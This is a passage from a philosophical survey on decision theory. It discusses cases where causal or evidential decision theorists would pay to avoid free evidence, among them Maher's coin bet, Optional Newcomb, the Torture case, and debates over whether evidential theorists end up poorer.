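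One reply is that the agent could not have followed the cheaper plan. Ahmed and Salow report this reply on behalf of agents that violate expected utility theory and also pay to avoid information. According to the reply, the better option "was never genuinely available" because the agent knew that it would not carry that option out. The coin bettor is in the same position. It can look, but deciding to look does not ensure that it will later decline.

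This is a good defence of the payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that an evidential theorist would also pay on Monday if it expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. So if the agent makes a mistake, it must be in the later choice. Maher's later choice is less damaging to CDT than the one in the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he has made it. After seeing white tails and betting, Maher's coin bettor still thinks that heads is 69% likely and that the bet was a good one.

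A more radical reply is that rationality applies to each moment's choice separately. Ahmed and Salow, who cite the philosopher Brian Hedden for this view, compare it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two rational players can reach a result that is worse for both. An agent's earlier and later selves may likewise each choose rationally but together lose money. Ahmed and Salow endorse neither reply and say that neither is decisive.

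Schwarz reports a similar argument from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, about an agent that takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A predictor has arranged the contents so that the agent has reason to think, whether or not it swaps, that the next box holds $100 more. CDT recommends the swap, and if the prediction is right, the agent loses $60. Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons among the agent's temporal parts. Schwarz answers that these temporal parts care only about the total payoff, and that no such tragedy can arise among agents like that. He thinks the set-up favours evidential theorists, because the predictor has filled their boxes more generously.

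Schwarz's point about shared aims also makes the Prisoner's Dilemma an imperfect model of the coin bet. The earlier and later selves both want the bettor to end up with as much money as possible. They disagree because they have different credences, and the later self has all of the earlier self's evidence and more.

Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that a change in CDT's advice over time can be harmless. Before a Newcomb predictor examines an agent, CDT recommends committing to one box, and even paying to do so, because the commitment would affect the prediction. Afterwards it recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer causally influence what is in the opaque box. They argue that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday in the opt-out case, and that the sure loss there makes the inconsistency much more serious. The coin bettor's change of mind is easier to justify, because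 the bettor learns between its two decisions that it looked. This is an ordinary response to evidence, although the bettor could predict that part of the evidence exactly.

A causal theorist who finds the sure loss unacceptable could revise the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version called policy-CDT, under which an agent follows the plan it would have committed to at the outset, even if it had no power to commit. Such an agent would not pay to opt out, because refusing both offers is better than paying, whatever the boxes contain. In the one-stage Adversarial Offer it would still buy a box and lose money on average. In the coin bet it would look, and then bet only after white heads. The drawback is that, after white tails, it would turn down a bet that its current credences favour, because its plan was based on credences it no longer has.

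Policy-CDT also makes an agent's choice depend on when its decision problem began. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the decision problem begins on Thursday, policy-CDT recommends taking one box, because a commitment made then would have influenced the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, the problem begins on Saturday, and policy-CDT recommends taking both.

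## Evidential decision theory and other agents that avoid evidence

Evidential decision theorists will also pay to avoid free evidence, though in a different set of cases. A causal theorist who finds CDT's refusals of evidence unacceptable might consider switching to EDT because it recommends looking in Maher's coin bet.

### The coin bet reversed

In the coin bet with Finkelstein, CDT calculates the value of looking from the agent's present credence in hidden heads. EDT uses the agent's credence given that it looks, which is 0.9. At that credence, looking is worth 35 cents. Not looking is worth 0, so an evidential theorist looks.

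Suppose Finkelstein reverses his policy. He leaves the hidden quarter tails up if he predicts that the agent will look and heads up if he predicts that it won't, and he is still right 90% of the time. An agent that looks has a credence of only 0.1 that the hidden quarter is heads up before it sees the white quarter. Seeing heads on the white quarter raises this to 0.31, still well below two thirds, so the agent declines the bet whatever it sees. An agent that does not look has a credence of 0.9 in heads, so it bets.

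| Finkelstein's policy | Theory | Value of looking | Value of not looking | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads if he predicts a look | EDT | +35 | 0 | Look |
| Heads if he predicts a look | CDT | −25 | 0 | Do not look |
| Tails if he predicts a look | EDT | 0 | +35 | Do not look |
| Tails if he predicts a look | CDT | 0 | −25 | Look |

The figures for CDT assume that the agent is equally likely to look or not. In the reversed bet, an evidential theorist would pay up to 35 cents not to look, and a causal theorist would pay up to 25 cents to look. The causal theorist has no use for the evidence, since it would decline the bet whatever it saw. It would pay to look because not looking would convince it that the hidden quarter is heads up, and it would then make a bet it now considers bad.

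The evidential theorist refuses to look for a different reason, which is that looking is bad news about the hidden quarter. The theorist weighs the states by c(K | L) both when deciding whether to look and when deciding whether to bet, and so approves in advance of whatever they will do after looking. As in the proof that looking is ratifiable, the evidence itself therefore never counts against looking, provided that the later acts are not symptomatic.

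Committing to a plan in advance always removes a causal theorist's reason to refuse free evidence, but it does not remove the evidential theorist's reason here. If the evidential theorist looks, the best plan is never to bet, and that is still worth 35 cents less than not looking.

### An optional look in Newcomb's problem

An evidential theorist may also refuse to look because its later choice is evidence of something that the choice does not cause. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb case, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless it pays them $1. The agent then takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes. If it has seen the contents, it will take both under either theory, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about the million and taking both pays $1,000 more.

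Seeing inside the opaque box is bad news for an evidential agent, because it will then take both boxes, and people who take both usually find the opaque one empty. If it does not see inside, it will take only the opaque box and probably find the million. EDT therefore recommends paying the dollar to avoid seeing inside. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it has seen inside, so it does not pay.

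The evidential theorist would pay far more than a dollar to avoid looking. Wells calculates in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent would pay up to $799,000, the difference between the values EDT assigns to taking one box and taking both.

Skyrms used a similar peek under the opaque box to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. He cites a 1980 paper by Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz and his own 1982 work for the earlier finding.

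Arntzenius traces the problem to the credences that EDT relies on. An agent's credence in a state equals the average of the credences it expects to have later, but its credence in the state given an act need not equal the average of its expected later credences given that act. In Newcomb's problem, before the agent looks in the opaque box, its credence that the million is there is 0.9 given that it takes one box and 0.1 given that it takes both. After it looks, both credences will be 1 or both will be 0. The agent can therefore foresee that it will prefer taking both boxes, whatever it sees.

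This is also a problem for one defence of EDT. Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells explored the idea that an agent who follows EDT and takes into account what they are about to choose will take both boxes, because that knowledge makes the act itself uninformative about the prediction. Skyrms objects that this knowledge is also free information, which EDT may recommend against using.

Commitment helps in Optional Newcomb, because an evidential theorist that could bind itself to taking one box would let the experimenters show it the contents instead of paying a dollar to avoid seeing them.

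### Paying to spoil a signal

Isaacs and Levinstein find Optional Newcomb less troubling for EDT than their own case, Torture, in which no later decision is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, he sees a light in each of two rounds. The light has a 90% chance of being green if the coin landed heads and a 90% chance of being red if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that the light in any later round is red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

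John now sees a red light. If he is someone who does not pay, his credence that he faces torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first. Red is then weaker evidence of tails, so his credence that he faces torture is lower. An evidential theorist who cares enough about avoiding torture will pay.

For exact figures, Isaacs and Levinstein add a detail. One of the two lights is bright and the other dim, in random order, so John never has the same experience twice. Suppose that he sees a dim red light. If he does not pay when he sees red, the dim light has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads. If he does pay, these chances rise to 94.5% and 14.5%. The increase is the same in percentage points, but it is proportionally much larger after heads. His credence in torture is therefore

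0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 0.867

if he pays, against 0.9 if he does not.

Paying doesn't affect the coin, so a causal theorist keeps the dollar. A follower of functional decision theory, which compares what would happen if the agent's decision procedure gave different outputs, also keeps it. That theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so Isaacs and Levinstein think that Torture isolates what is wrong with EDT better than Newcomb's problem does. John pays only to make his present evidence less alarming, whereas the agent in Optional Newcomb pays to stop its later self from making a choice that it now considers bad.

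A defender of EDT could point out that torture follows a smaller share of red lights for people who pay than for people who do not. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but say that the share is smaller only because payers produce extra red lights. The captors torture the same proportion of payers as of non-payers. It seems right to judge the payment by counting people rather than lights, because John wants to avoid torture and does not care about the number of red lights.

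Another reply relies on a disputed view about evidence, on which John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. In the original case, his credence in torture would then be about 0.84 whether or not he paid, so EDT would recommend keeping his money. The bright and dim lights block this reply. Isaacs and Levinstein also grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's recommendation, but they reject the requirement because it sometimes forbids every act.

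### Do evidential theorists end up poorer?

Evidential theorists often defend EDT by pointing out that one-boxers tend to leave Newcomb's problem much richer than two-boxers, an argument known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Arntzenius and Wells each tried to make a similar argument against EDT, using cases in which an evidential theorist would pay to avoid information.

In Arntzenius's case, as Wells presents it, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells an agent whether it will win its bet, and the agent must then bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Whether the agent is told it will win or lose, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff. An evidential theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while always betting on the Yankees would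 gain an average of 70 cents.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that this comparison mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, EDT favours the Yankees. Afterwards, bettors do better with the Red Sox, whether they know they will win or know they will lose. EDT does not recommend the bet with the lower average return among people in the agent's position at either stage.

Wells accepts this reply and adds that a causal theorist cannot count on betting on the Yankees either. Once the agent knows that it will lose, the more confident it is that it will bet on the Yankees, the more confident it must be that the Red Sox will win. Either kind of agent would pay a small fee before the season to silence the predictor if it could.

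Wells's own case aims to give both agents the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor guesses which it will do and then sets a light:

- If the box contains the check and he predicts that the agent will take it for free, he turns the light on.
- If the box contains the bill and he predicts that the agent will pay for it, he leaves the light off.
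- Otherwise, he tosses a coin to decide.

The agent may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the light is on. An agent that pays for the box can be sure it contains the check, for a net gain of $3,000. If the agent takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it contains the bill, and the expected gain is about $2,670. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,670, so EDT again recommends paying.

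Before looking, however, the evidential theorist thinks that paying for the box wastes $3,000, so they give up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. They then take the box for free and lose $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

An evidential theorist that could commit itself to taking the box for free would do as well as a causal theorist. Wells does not think this excuses EDT, because the causal theorist cannot commit itself either and still does better. He would excuse a theory only if no other theory could avoid the bad result without commitment. That standard does not excuse CDT in Maher's coin bet, because an evidential theorist looks without any commitment.

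Ahmed (2020), in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidential theorists do worse than causal theorists given the same opportunities. He identifies four possible problems in the example and argues that evidential theorists do at least as well in each. He also offers a case in which causal theorists have the same opportunities as evidential theorists but end up poorer.

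Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's complaint about Wells's comparison. The two agents know that they will follow different theories later, so they have different evidence when they decide whether to look. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer expects to find the million and a two-boxer does not, so if this difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it also makes the original argument for EDT unfair.

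Weatherson adds a game in which a demon tries to guess how a coin landed from what the agent does. Evidential theorists average 42 units, and followers of one version of CDT average 127. But if the largest prize is cut from 400 units to below 60, evidential theorists average more, even though the advice of both theories stays the same. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists cannot coherently use average winnings to argue for their theory. This undermines a popular argument for EDT but doesn't show that EDT's advice is wrong.

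### Agents that break other assumptions

Both theories depart from Good's theorem only when some act is evidence about the states. Pruss (2026) also has to exclude such cases in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*. He asks when the theorem covers an experiment that makes something happen, such as starting a car to read its fuel gauge. One of his conditions is that each result has the same probability whether or not the agent learns it. Maher's coin bet fails this condition because the white quarter has a 74% chance of being heads if the agent looks and a 26% chance if it does not.

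Other agents refuse free evidence even when no act is symptomatic, because they break a different assumption of the theorem.

Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. These preferences, known as Allais preferences, violate expected utility theory. Ahmed and Salow describe a lottery in which the two choices differ only in what happens if one of 89 tickets comes up. Someone who learned whether one of those tickets had come up would see no difference between the choices, so in at least one of them they would become willing to take the option they now reject. They should therefore refuse to find out.

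Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, imagine 10 black and 10 white marbles divided in some unknown way between two urns of ten. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent's credence in black is 0.5, so a bet that wins 3 units on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1 unit. Learning which urn was selected would make that credence imprecise, spreading it over the whole range from 0 to 1. A cautious agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility would then decline the bet, so it would pay almost 1 unit not to learn. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

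Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of these are even. Wherever the hand is, looking favours the wrong answer to whether its position is odd or even. If the observer can bet on odd or even for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1, they will buy the losing bet after looking. They cannot correct for this because they do not know exactly what evidence they have received.

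An agent who is not certain that she will update rationally may avoid free evidence. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines that Ann can watch one toss of a fair coin before deciding whether to bet on the next. A correct bet wins $1 and an incorrect one loses $2, so she currently prefers not to bet. But she suspects that after seeing the coin land on one side, she might become 90% confident that it will land on the other side next, and make a bet with an expected loss of 50 cents. Even a small chance of this makes looking a bad idea, because the first toss gives her no useful information about the second.

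In another version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is informative. Ann should still refuse to look if she thinks she has more than a one in seven chance of overreacting. Maher's coin bettor, by contrast, expects to update correctly.

Critics of alternatives to expected utility theory often object that those alternatives can recommend refusing free evidence. Neth answers that expected utility theory can too, unless the agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization. He thinks doubts like Ann's may explain why people sometimes turn down medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day.
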